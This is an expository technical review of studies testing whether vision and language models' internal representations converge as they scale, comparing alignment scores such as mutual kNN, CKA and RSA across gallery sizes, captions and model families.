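Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and measured mutual kNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved more tasks were more alike.

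This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count. Forty-nine of the 78 models share one design, ResNet-18, and differ only in their training images, which range from ordinary photographs to synthetic images. Another 12 are ResNet-50s, one of them untrained. Only the remaining 17, all vision transformers, come in a range of sizes. The weak models were probably weak mostly because of their training images, and training on different synthetic patterns is an obvious reason for two networks to differ.

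To compare vision models with language models, the same researchers used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They scored each pair of models on its best-matching pair of layers, again with k = 10. Alignment rose roughly in a straight line as the language models got better at predicting text, and better vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, scored higher than models trained on pictures alone, but lost some of this alignment after further training to classify images.

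The scores reached only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours.

The main plot includes three families of language models. Huh and colleagues added the others for a second plot, which compares alignment with scores on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Their appendix names the families, and Koepke and colleagues list the sizes:

| Family | Parameters | Plot |
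|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 560 million; 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion | Main |
| OpenLLaMA | 3, 7 and 13 billion | Main |
| LLaMA | 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion | Main |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | Second |
| Gemma | 2 and 7 billion | Second |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Second |
| Mixtral | 8 × 7 billion (eight subnetworks, of which only some process each token) | Second |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | Second |

The main plot's horizontal axis shows capability, calculated as 1 minus the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of web text. Capability does not always rise with parameter count. When Koepke and colleagues tested the same models on Wikipedia text, OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters predicted it better than BLOOMZ with 7.1 billion. The models also differ in their training data, so the upward line cannot isolate the effect of parameter count.

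#### The choice of score

Huh and colleagues chose mutual kNN after CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They then tried a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The fewer neighbours they included, the clearer the rise in alignment became. They suggest that it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

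That view is reasonable, but picking a score partly because it shows a trend makes the trend look more general than it is. Gröger and colleagues later found that the rise in neighbourhood agreement remains after correcting for chance, while the rise in global similarity does not.

### Fifteen million pictures instead of a thousand

A gallery is the set of inputs in which a study looks for nearest neighbours. In a gallery of 1,024, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. For example, one Wikipedia caption describes a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog, and its ten closest captions in the small gallery include ones describing a mountain, a farmhouse and a street in Vienna. In a gallery of a million, the ten closest are mostly captions for pictures of other lighthouses or other pictures of the island.

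Koepke and colleagues suspected that vision and language models agree in small galleries partly because there is little to choose from. If the query is a captioned photograph of a car and the gallery contains only a few other cars, both models will pick those. In a gallery of millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make and model, so the two models match the query to different pictures even though both matches are good.

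To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to 1 million Wikipedia pictures and then to 15 million captioned pictures from the web. The models were DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. The score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with the smallest gallery to 0.008 with the largest.

#### The score falls but its ratio to chance rises

The score expected by chance, roughly k divided by the number of pictures, also falls as the gallery grows.

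| Gallery | k | Score | Chance | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

(In a revised version of the study, Koepke and colleagues give a ratio of about 800 for 15 million pictures, but that figure fits a gallery of 1 million.)

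The ratio suggests that the models agree on more than broad categories. Suppose that two models always picked their ten neighbours at random from the same m pictures. They would share 10/m of their neighbours on average. A score of 0.135 would then correspond to a set of 74 pictures out of 1,024, or about 7% of the gallery, and a score of 0.008 to 1,250 out of 15 million, or less than 0.01%.

However, the same average could come from a few perfect matches. The researchers report that most of the remaining matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels. With k = 1, a score of 0.001 is about one match in 1,024 queries, so the ratio of 15,000 depends on about one picture.

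The high ratio therefore suggests that vision and language models share some structure, though it can't show how fine that structure is. The low score is evidence against the stronger claim that their representations are identical, because identical representations would score 1 in a gallery of any size. Neither number is a test of convergence, which would require comparing the scores of different models within one gallery.

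#### The trend in a larger gallery

With 1,024 pictures, stronger language models clearly aligned better with DINOv2, as in the original study. With 1 million pictures and k = 10 neighbours, all the language models scored close to zero and the trend largely vanished. It returned when the researchers set k to 1% of the pictures, or 10,000 neighbours out of 1 million. At 1%, the level of alignment also stayed about the same as the number of pictures grew, even at 15 million.

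Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original trend concerns fairly coarse agreement. But as noted earlier, the trend is weak when CKA counts all pairs. The rise is therefore clear at an intermediate level of detail, when comparing the 1% of the gallery closest to each input, but not when comparing all distances or the ten best matches in a million.

It is less certain that the trend disappears at 1 million than that the scores fall. If every model's score dropped to a fiftieth of its former value, the differences between models would shrink by the same factor, and a real trend would look flat on the same plot. A rank correlation between language skill and alignment in the large gallery would show whether stronger models still align better.

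#### Models of the same modality stay alike

Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input, to check whether mutual kNN falls in large galleries for all pairs. The share of queries with the same single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size for the 3- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2.

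Those pairs come from the same developers and share a training recipe, so their high agreement is unsurprising. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder make a fairer control because they were trained differently. They agreed less, but their agreement was still fairly stable. Over the range where agreement between vision and language fell by a factor of 50, agreement within a modality fell by at most a factor of two.

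Whichever models are used, the controls have one advantage: both models in a same-modality pair receive exactly the same input, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. To reduce this difference, the researchers had a version of Google's Gemini write new captions of about 500 words for all 1 million Wikipedia pictures. The new captions raised scores at every gallery size, but scores still fell as the gallery grew. This decline also occurred with larger models, with other vision models, with language models from the Gemma and Mistral families, and when the researchers chose the best layers anew for each gallery. Scores fell in the same way in tests that paired text with video and with sound, in galleries of up to 100,000.

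#### Good neighbours, but different ones

A low score could mean that at least one of the models finds poor neighbours. To check, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with Gemini captions averaging 981 words. They took one query picture per class and looked for its nearest neighbour in a gallery of up to 49 other pictures per class. With the full gallery, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46.1% of the time for DINOv2 and 58.0% for OpenLLaMA. The two models picked the same picture in only about 11% of cases.

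With one gallery picture per class, the models picked the same picture in 23.1% of cases, but both were right in only 11.7%. For example, both matched a photograph of a bookshop to a library. Such agreement is real similarity between the models, but it does not measure their accuracy.

Agreement of 11% in a gallery of about 49,000 pictures is far above the roughly 0.002% expected by chance, and higher than the 5.8% found in the small Wikipedia gallery. Long captions therefore allow a good deal of detailed agreement, at least when another AI model wrote them while looking at the pictures.

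The revised study by Koepke and colleagues compares the alignment scores between vision and language models with the scores between two vision models on the same ImageNet pictures. The vision-language scores were 83% to 92% as high on CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high on RSA, which compares the rankings of all the pairwise distances. The gap arises because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which representations vary most. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only each model's top three directions, and 0.55 when they included all of them.

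Pairs of models of the same modality continued to agree when the researchers included the extra directions, so those directions were not just noise. Longer captions raised alignment only up to a limit, somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models both record fine detail consistently but organise it differently. They suggest that each modality has its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it.

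#### Several captions for one picture

The original test gives each image exactly one caption, although an image can have many good descriptions and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues removed this restriction by adding up to 12 generated images per caption, or up to 11 generated captions per image. Alignment, measured by mutual kNN with k = 10, fell from 0.119 to 0.012 with the added images and from 0.110 to 0.008 with the added captions.

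This drop comes more from the score than from the models. An image's nearest neighbours become other images with the same caption, which have no counterparts among the texts, so the two lists of neighbours can hardly overlap. CKA and RSA barely changed on the same data. The April 2026 version of the study left open whether the drop was a flaw in the score or a real loss of alignment, but the revised version attributes it to the score.

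### Newer language models leave the line

A trend among the models of 2024 may not hold for later ones, even on the original 1,024 pictures. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 original language models to predict alignment from a benchmark score, then applied it to 36 newer models. The newer models have between 270 million and 70 billion parameters and include Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and several models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The vision models were four sizes of DINOv2.

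They judged the line by R², which is 1 if the line predicts every new model's alignment exactly, 0 if it does no better than predicting the new models' average for each one, and negative if it does worse.

| Benchmark | 19 original models | 36 newer models | 25 newer base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
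| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |

The main text of the April version gives a more negative range for the last four benchmarks, from −8.6 to −3.7. That range probably covers only the newer models in the accompanying plot, which beat Llama 3 70B on at least one benchmark. The April appendix gives −1.75 to −0.58 for all 36 models, and the revision uses that range throughout.

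On the last four benchmarks, newer models that outperform Llama 3 70B do not align better with DINOv2 than it does. Their alignment seems to level off or fall. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also depart from the trend line, so instruction tuning and training on reasoning can't fully explain this.

#### How much a negative R² proves

A line can predict scores badly even if alignment is still rising. Suppose it predicts 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 for three new models, and their actual scores are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. Alignment rises exactly as fast as predicted, but R² is −12.5 because the errors are large compared with the differences between the models' scores. For the same reason, R² tends to be lower in a narrower group of models. The slightly negative values for base models on HellaSwag and Wikitext are therefore weak evidence that the trend has broken.

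Fitting curves that can bend gives better evidence than fitting straight lines. Koepke and colleagues fitted such curves to calibrated CKA and RSA for all 55 models. On every benchmark, the curves flattened over the range of the newer models.

Part of the failure may still come from the benchmarks. Developers now train small models heavily on mathematics and reasoning, which can raise their test scores without improving their general knowledge of language as much. In the plots by Koepke and colleagues, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters beats Llama 3.1 with 70 billion at arithmetic, but it predicts Wikipedia text only about as well as OLMo with 1 billion. Its arithmetic score places such a model further to the right on the plot, so it falls below a line drawn through older models even if its representations are not unusual.

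This would explain why the old line works best on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closer to the measure in the original plot. Koepke and colleagues give those two benchmarks less weight because recent models already do well on them. But the explanation is incomplete, because with calibrated RSA and CKA in place of mutual kNN, R² for the newer models is negative on HellaSwag and Wikitext too (−0.42 to −0.07). With CKA, the line explained at most 32% of the variation even among the original models, so there was hardly a trend to continue. But with RSA, it had explained 60% on HellaSwag and 69% on Wikitext.

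### Better captions bring back a correlation

Herbst and colleagues asked whether the Wikipedia captions obscured a trend, since many of them only name a place or a person and so give a language model little information. They compared 21 generative language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several sets of 1,024 captioned pictures, and correlated alignment with the language models' accuracy on MMLU.

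The 95% intervals in the table are rough calculations from the correlations and the number of models. They treat the models as independent, but many belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, written by people | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% of their length | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
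| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| CC3M: short, written by a model | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |

Shortening the detailed captions hardly weakened the correlation, so length alone does not explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and to describe what is visible. One of their shortened captions still mentions a black teddy bear, its blue hat and the wooden floor, while a typical Wikipedia caption might give only the name of a village.

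The intervals overlap so much that the order of the caption sets is uncertain. But the correlation on detailed captions is clearly above zero, and it is the same after calibration. Performance on ARC correlated with alignment even more strongly, at 0.73. Performance on GSM8K did not correlate significantly with alignment, which fits the idea that arithmetic has little to do with what pictures show and supports the suspicion that GSM8K was a poor benchmark for testing the original trend.

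#### Correlation and saturation can both be true

Herbst and colleagues present their result as evidence that the trend persists for newer models, but their 21 models also include older ones, such as the BLOOMZ family. A correlation of 0.66 across the whole range could arise even if alignment rose from weak to middling models and then stayed flat among the strongest. To rule out such a plateau, the researchers would have to repeat Koepke and colleagues' test with detailed captions, fitting the trend to the older models and testing it on the newer ones.

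The reply also doesn't address the objection about gallery size. It uses ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, the same proportion at which Koepke and colleagues found that the original trend held. The two studies also use different vision models, one DINOv3 and the other DINOv2.

They agree about the captions. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed ones, calibrated CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 with short new captions to 0.82 with long ones. The original Wikipedia captions even reduced agreement between language models, which were all given the same text. So noise in the captions had lowered the scores in the 2024 study and in the tests that followed it.

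#### How low is 0.16?

Herbst and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs to measure models trained to match pictures with text. CLIP scored 0.199, the much newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored 0.218, and SigLIP 2 scored only 0.079. On these captions, even explicit training to match the two modalities leads to little more than two shared neighbours out of ten, which is not far above the top score of 2024, 0.16.

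All the scores rise with better captions. On the DOCCI pictures, CLIP reached 0.292 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B reached 0.445. The earlier scores, above 0.3 across modalities and about 0.5 within one modality, came from language models built to produce text embeddings, so ordinary generative models may score lower.

The language models' representations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, but when Herbst and colleagues compressed them to about 100, their alignment with DINOv2 hardly changed. Most of a language model's dimensions evidently contribute little to its alignment with vision models.

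### The response from the hypothesis's side

Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, listed several follow-up projects on a personal web page in April 2026 but did not list a reply to the critique by Koepke and colleagues. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for feedback and, in the revision, for discussing their disagreements openly. Before the critique appeared, Isola told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the research community considered the hypothesis obvious and the other half considered it obviously wrong. The magazine reported that one of the main disputes was already about which inputs to compare.

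The 2024 paper contains a partial answer, the weaker hypothesis that alignment rises only to a limit set by the information that images and text share. A plateau would fit this hypothesis, and Huh and colleagues wrote that the limit "might or might not be practically important". But they attribute the limit to missing information, and Koepke and colleagues found that a gap remained even when captions ran to many hundreds of words. If Koepke and colleagues are right that vision and language models arrange the same details differently, better captions will not close the gap.

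### What depends on the test

Separately trained vision and language models agree on which inputs are similar far more often than chance would predict, but less often than two models of the same modality do. Both findings are well established and hold across the caption sets, galleries and vision models in these studies. The rise in agreement from the weakest to the strongest language models of 2024 is also well established for neighbourhoods that cover about 1% of the gallery.

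Whether alignment has kept rising since then depends on the test. On Wikipedia captions, it seems to have levelled off, although less clearly when the benchmark measures text prediction. On detailed captions, stronger models align better overall, but the available correlations can't show whether the newest models still follow the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment rose slightly with language skill for video but not for sound, perhaps because the sound captions were very short.

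Koepke and colleagues kept the vision model fixed while the language models improved, which may also have limited how far alignment rose. Alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, so it probably wasn't because the smaller versions were too weak. But all four belong to one family, and nobody in this exchange has tested what happens when vision and language models improve together.

All these trends compare alignment with capability rather than parameter count. The Pythia family tests the effect of size more directly, and its raw alignment with vision fell as the models grew, largely because of noise in the captions. After Kutlu corrected for that noise, the trend with size differed between the study's two datasets, 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. The evidence from vision and language therefore gives little reason to expect that adding parameters without more or better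 training data will bring the two kinds of model closer together.

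## Which part of the representation converges

In 2026, three research groups re-analysed largely the same pairs of vision and language models and disagreed about which part of their representations becomes more alike. Their answers range from only the nearest neighbours to possibly the whole arrangement.

### Neighbours keep their trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues took 12 language models from the original experiment, with 560 million to 65 billion parameters, and paired each with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. They used the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The representations had from about 190 to about 8,200 entries, or 0.19 to 8 times the number of pictures, so CKA scores could contain a lot of chance similarity. For each pair, they took the score of the best-matching layers and calibrated it by shuffling the captions. They then correlated the calibrated scores with the language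 models' ranks at predicting text.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in similarity associated with capability. After calibration, this share fell from 74% to 20% for linear CKA but stayed above 70% for mutual kNN with k = 10. Calibration therefore removed most of the rise in global similarity with capability, though all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both kinds of score.

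The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because its expected chance level is already zero. Calibrating it by shuffling should therefore change little, yet its trend vanished. When Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA within four families of language models, the trends changed by at most 0.06. Until someone explains the difference, the −0.01 is weak evidence that global similarity has stopped growing.

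#### Who the neighbours are, and how close

Mutual kNN records which inputs are neighbours but not how near they are. To test the distances, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that measures the similarity of two vectors x and y as

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

With a small σ, only very close pairs of inputs affect the score. At σ = 0.1, calibrated scores fell to about zero, and most pairs of models were no more alike than expected by chance. At σ = 2 and σ = 5, the models were clearly aligned, but alignment no longer rose steadily with capability. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. This is the basis of their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

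The test at σ = 0.1 is weaker than it looks because it could easily miss real agreement about distances. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are close together, but the formula gives them a similarity of exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Almost every input then resembles only itself, which makes the similarity tables of any two models nearly identical, and raw scores were indeed close to 1.

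#### Video, and the relation to the Platonic view

The same team repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned video clips, using four sizes of a video model called VideoMAE. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend. Mutual kNN rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller ones seem to have acted as a bottleneck, which suggests that a trend can be hidden when one of the two models being compared is weak.

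Gröger and colleagues write that their hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. If all distances match between two models, all neighbours must match too, but matching neighbours do not guarantee matching distances. This argument applies to complete convergence, but not to the trend towards it. The positions of the broad clusters in two models could become more alike, raising global similarity, while the neighbours within each cluster still differ.

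Convergence on neighbours also doesn't mean that models agree on most of them, as the top score of 0.16 in the original experiment shows.

### Relations against distances

You and colleagues object that comparing mutual kNN with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual kNN is local and compares *relations*, meaning which inputs belong together, while CKA is global and compares numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only one of the trends survives calibration. To separate the two, they tested both relations and distances at the local and global scales.

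The comparison of global relations used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree over n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models have in common.

In the earlier six-word example, Model A puts violin, cello, flute, hammer, saw and drill at 0, 1, 3, 8, 9 and 12, and Model B puts them at 0, 1, 5, 7, 8 and 12. The order is the same, so each tree links every word to the next. The trees share all five links and score 1, although mutual kNN with k = 2 is only 0.67.

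To add distances, the researchers kept the shared links or neighbours and gave each one a weight. If a link has normalised length a in one model and b in the other, and a is the smaller, the weight is

(a/b)^(1/τ).

A smaller τ penalises differences in link length more heavily. The five links have lengths 1, 2, 5, 1 and 3 in model A and 1, 4, 2, 1 and 4 in model B. Without the normalisation, the score falls from 1 to 0.73 at τ = 1 and to 0.41 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, a 1% mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37.

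You et al. applied this method to the same 204 pairs and calibrated every score. They also measured the rank correlation between alignment and the language model's parameter count within each family, holding the vision model fixed.

| Agreement required | Mutual kNN: score kept | Mutual kNN: correlation with size | Tree: score kept | Tree: correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations only | 100% | 0.913 | 100% | 0.770 |
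| τ = 1 | 86% | 0.735 | 83% | 0.645 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 0.376 | 35% | 0.388 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 0.269 | 5.5% | 0.353 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.293 | 0.23% | 0.128 |

The scores had to fall because no weight can exceed 1, but the correlations could have stayed the same, since shrinking every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. You et al. tested the fall in the correlations from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 by recomputing it for all 17,280 ways of reassigning the model sizes within families, and found it statistically significant at both scales. They conclude that relations converge both locally and globally, while distances converge much less.

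The strictest settings add little evidence, though. If two models share a tenth of their neighbours, there are about 1,000 shared neighbour relations among 1,024 inputs. Their weights total about 400 at τ = 0.1 but less than 1 at τ = 0.0001. A score based on so little weight is mostly noise, which weakens any correlation with model size, so the drop at τ = 0.1 is better evidence.

The pattern also appeared with cosine similarity, with distances adapted to the local shape of the data, and in 143 pairs of video and language models. The correlations are within model families, so they come closer to isolating the effect of parameter count than a ranking by capability does. But they depend on the usual cut-off for extreme values, which can change the direction of a trend, as it did for the BLOOMZ models.

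#### How global is the tree?

Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Much of the tree is therefore local. In model A above, four of the five links join a word to its nearest neighbour, and only the link from flute to hammer connects the instruments with the tools.

In 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. This helps explain why tree overlap and mutual kNN ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

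The remaining links bridge separate groups of inputs. They matched more often than chance in 93% of model pairs at middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. Shi and colleagues also checked whether this agreement rose with size in the BLOOMZ family, but the result was inconclusive. Models therefore share some global relations, but whether they share more as they grow remains open.

### When two studies will disagree

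Shi and colleagues also offer a general explanation for the conflicting results. They describe every test of alignment as a *criterion* with four parts:

- the relation it compares, such as neighbours or distances;
- the mismatch it tolerates;
- the scale, which for neighbours is k divided by the number of inputs;
- the protocol, which covers preprocessing, the choice of layers and the correction for chance.

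One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Exact agreement on all distances is the strongest criterion. It implies agreement on distances up to a common factor, which implies agreement on the order of all distances. That order determines each input's nearest neighbours and the minimum spanning tree, but neither of these determines the other. Mathematicians call this kind of partial ordering a lattice, and Shi and colleagues call their account the Lattice Representation Hypothesis.

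On this account, two studies of the same models can disagree because they use different criteria. Models can pass a weaker criterion and fail a stronger one, but not the reverse. When neither criterion implies the other, as with neighbours and trees, models can pass either one and fail the other.

The hypothesis is hard to refute when stated this broadly, because two studies' criteria almost always differ in some way. Its predictions about particular choices are more useful.

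#### The scale of a neighbourhood

Mutual kNN with a fixed k, such as 10, tests finer agreement as the gallery grows. The tenth-nearest neighbour is closer to the input in a larger gallery, so a smaller disagreement between two models can remove it from one model's list of neighbours.

Shi and colleagues measured how the score changes as the gallery grows from 256 to 16,384 photographs. For 15 pairs of vision and language models, the median score with k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling of the gallery reduced the score by about a third, whereas a score due to chance would halve. Each doubling reduced the score by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

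Scores changed little when k grew in proportion to the gallery. The medians for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other at the same ratio of k to gallery size. So the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found in their gallery of millions comes at least partly from testing at a finer scale. But the different rates of decline support their view that vision and language models agree less on fine detail than models of the same modality do.

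#### The choice of layers

Calibrating the best CKA score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. Shi and colleagues expected this only in model families where the highest chance level among the layer pairs grows as fast as the best raw score.

The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
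|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted that it would weaken there too. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

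When the researchers instead chose the layers in advance, either halfway through each model or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. So the loss of the CKA trend doesn't prove that global similarity has stopped growing.

All Pythia sizes share the same training text, so the surviving trend in Pythia is evidence that more parameters can increase global similarity to vision models. But Kutlu found that raw CKA fell as Pythia models grew. The two studies used different pictures and captions, and nobody has yet shown which difference reversed the trend.

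#### Stretched distances or disordered ones

Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods might stretch distances differently but keep neighbours in the same order. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens for two idealised contrastive learners. With enough data, the learners' representations put all distances in exactly the same order, but their CKA stays below 1.

Trained vision and language models do not fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues looked for an increasing function to turn one model's distances into the other's. The best one explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The rest is scatter, meaning the models rank many distances differently. Such scatter can reduce agreement on neighbours as well as on distances, which may be why so few neighbours match even for the best pairs.

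### Strong global agreement without a rise

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models with one another, from older ones such as BERT and GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral. They found that the models' representations were more alike in the overall arrangement of sentences than in small neighbourhoods, which looks like the opposite of the Aristotelian hypothesis.

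The score is a version of RSA that can compare only pairs of sentences where one is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. On 10,000 web sentences, agreement was about 0.10 when neighbourhoods covered 0.5% of the sentences, 0.31 when they covered 20%, and 0.53 over all pairs.

The method's selection of pairs may exaggerate the contrast. It includes pairs that are close in one model but far apart in the other, which lowers the measured agreement. Pairs of near neighbours also span a narrower range of distances, which tends to lower a correlation. Small neighbourhoods can still score high, though, and the score was perfect for them in one of Wu and Khosla's 20-point examples.

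Even at face value, the numbers do not contradict Gröger and colleagues, because they measure how much models agree, not whether agreement rises with capability. Suppose agreement in small neighbourhoods is 0.06 among weak models and 0.10 among strong ones, while overall agreement is 0.53 in both groups. Overall agreement is then much higher, but only neighbourhood agreement rises with capability. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction, and they averaged over pairs of models without testing for a trend with size. The two studies also compared different kinds of models and used different scores.

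#### What the shared arrangement responds to

The same study shows that models' agreement on ordinary text can leave out important distinctions. Wu and Khosla compared one model's arrangement of the original sentences with a second model's arrangement after they replaced some of the sentences with altered ones. If alignment falls, the shared arrangement is sensitive to the alteration.

Scrambling the words lowered alignment from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44. Changing the logic of a sentence, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But swapping who did what to whom, for example by changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference.

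The models may still represent who advised whom. Among hundreds of sentences on different topics, the two versions may lie so close together that swapping them hardly affects the overall pattern. A high score on such sentences is therefore weak evidence that models represent that distinction in the same way. Alignment was still 0.31 when both models received lists of invented words, so part of the agreement does not depend on meaning.

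### What a forecast must specify

"Larger models will represent the world more alike" is too vague to check, since different tests of the same models can give opposite answers. A forecast needs to state at least the following:

- **The models.** Two language models may behave differently from a language model and a vision model. If only one side grows, the other may limit the trend.
- **The quantity that grows.** This could be parameters, data, compute or capability, and the forecast should give its range.
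- **The outcome.** The forecast should say whether it concerns the level of alignment or its slope, and give a number.
- **The relation and its scale.** For neighbours, the forecast should fix both k and the size of the gallery. For distances, it should say how large a mismatch counts as agreement.
- **The inputs.** Varied web sentences, detailed captions and sentences that differ only in who did what test different kinds of agreement.
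- **The protocol.** Extreme values, the choice of layers and the correction for chance can each change the direction of a trend.

A forecaster could predict, for example, that within one model family trained on identical text, a model with 70 billion parameters will score at least 0.02 higher than one with 7 billion on mutual kNN with a named vision model. The forecaster would specify the middle layer of each model, a set of 10,000 pictures with detailed captions, k = 100, and one rule for handling extreme values. Anyone with access to the models could then test the prediction.

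## Language models compared from 160 million to 72 billion parameters

Comparing language models with each other avoids one problem of the vision studies, because both models receive the same text. It also lets researchers check small-model results against much larger models. In the fullest comparison so far, agreement between model families rises up to about 1 billion parameters and then changes little, at least on a score that covers all pairs of words. There is good evidence that language models with 70 billion parameters are alike, but almost none on whether they are more alike than smaller ones.

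### Comparing the directions that promote a word

Most studies compare activations, the vectors that a model computes as it reads a text. Murphy and Brostow mainly compared vectors that describe how a layer affects the model's output. A small change to a layer's activation changes the scores of all possible next words. They represented each word by the direction of change that raises its score the most.

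Let u_t be the vector with which the model scores word t at its output. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change at the chosen layer changes the final layer, averaged over many positions in Wikipedia passages. The direction for word t is then

v_t = Jᵀ u_t,

and a small nudge δ changes the word's score by roughly the inner product ⟨v_t, δ⟩.

Suppose a layer has only two entries, and the directions are (1, 0) for "rain", (0.8, 0.6) for "snow" and (0, 1) for "invoice". A nudge of 0.1 towards "rain" raises the score of "rain" by 0.1, raises "snow" by 0.08 and leaves "invoice" unchanged. Two models agree on this measure if nudging each towards the same word also raises the scores of the same other words.

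The 23 base models come from the families Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion), OLMo-2 (1 to 32 billion), Llama-3 (1 to 8 billion) and Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion). Models in the same family share training text and a vocabulary, so Murphy and Brostow compared only models from different families, which left 207 pairs.

Each of the 1,456 words had to be a single token in all five model families. Such words tend to be common, and common words align better between models, so rarer words might score lower.

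### Agreement rises, then levels off

Debiased CKA between model families averaged 0.50 at the first block of layers. It reached 0.78 about 60% of the way through the layers and stayed there until at least 87%, the depth at which the researchers studied the effect of size.

They fitted a straight line to the scores of all 207 pairs at that depth. They gave each combination of families its own starting level, so that a family that generally differs from the rest could not produce a slope by itself. CKA rose by 0.052 when both models were ten times larger, with a 95% interval of 0.022 to 0.087.

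Most of the growth came from models below about 1 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow say the larger models are on a plateau, but give no separate slope for them. This matters for extrapolation because a straight line with a slope of 0.052 would add about 0.10 between 1 and 70 billion parameters, while a plateau would add nothing.

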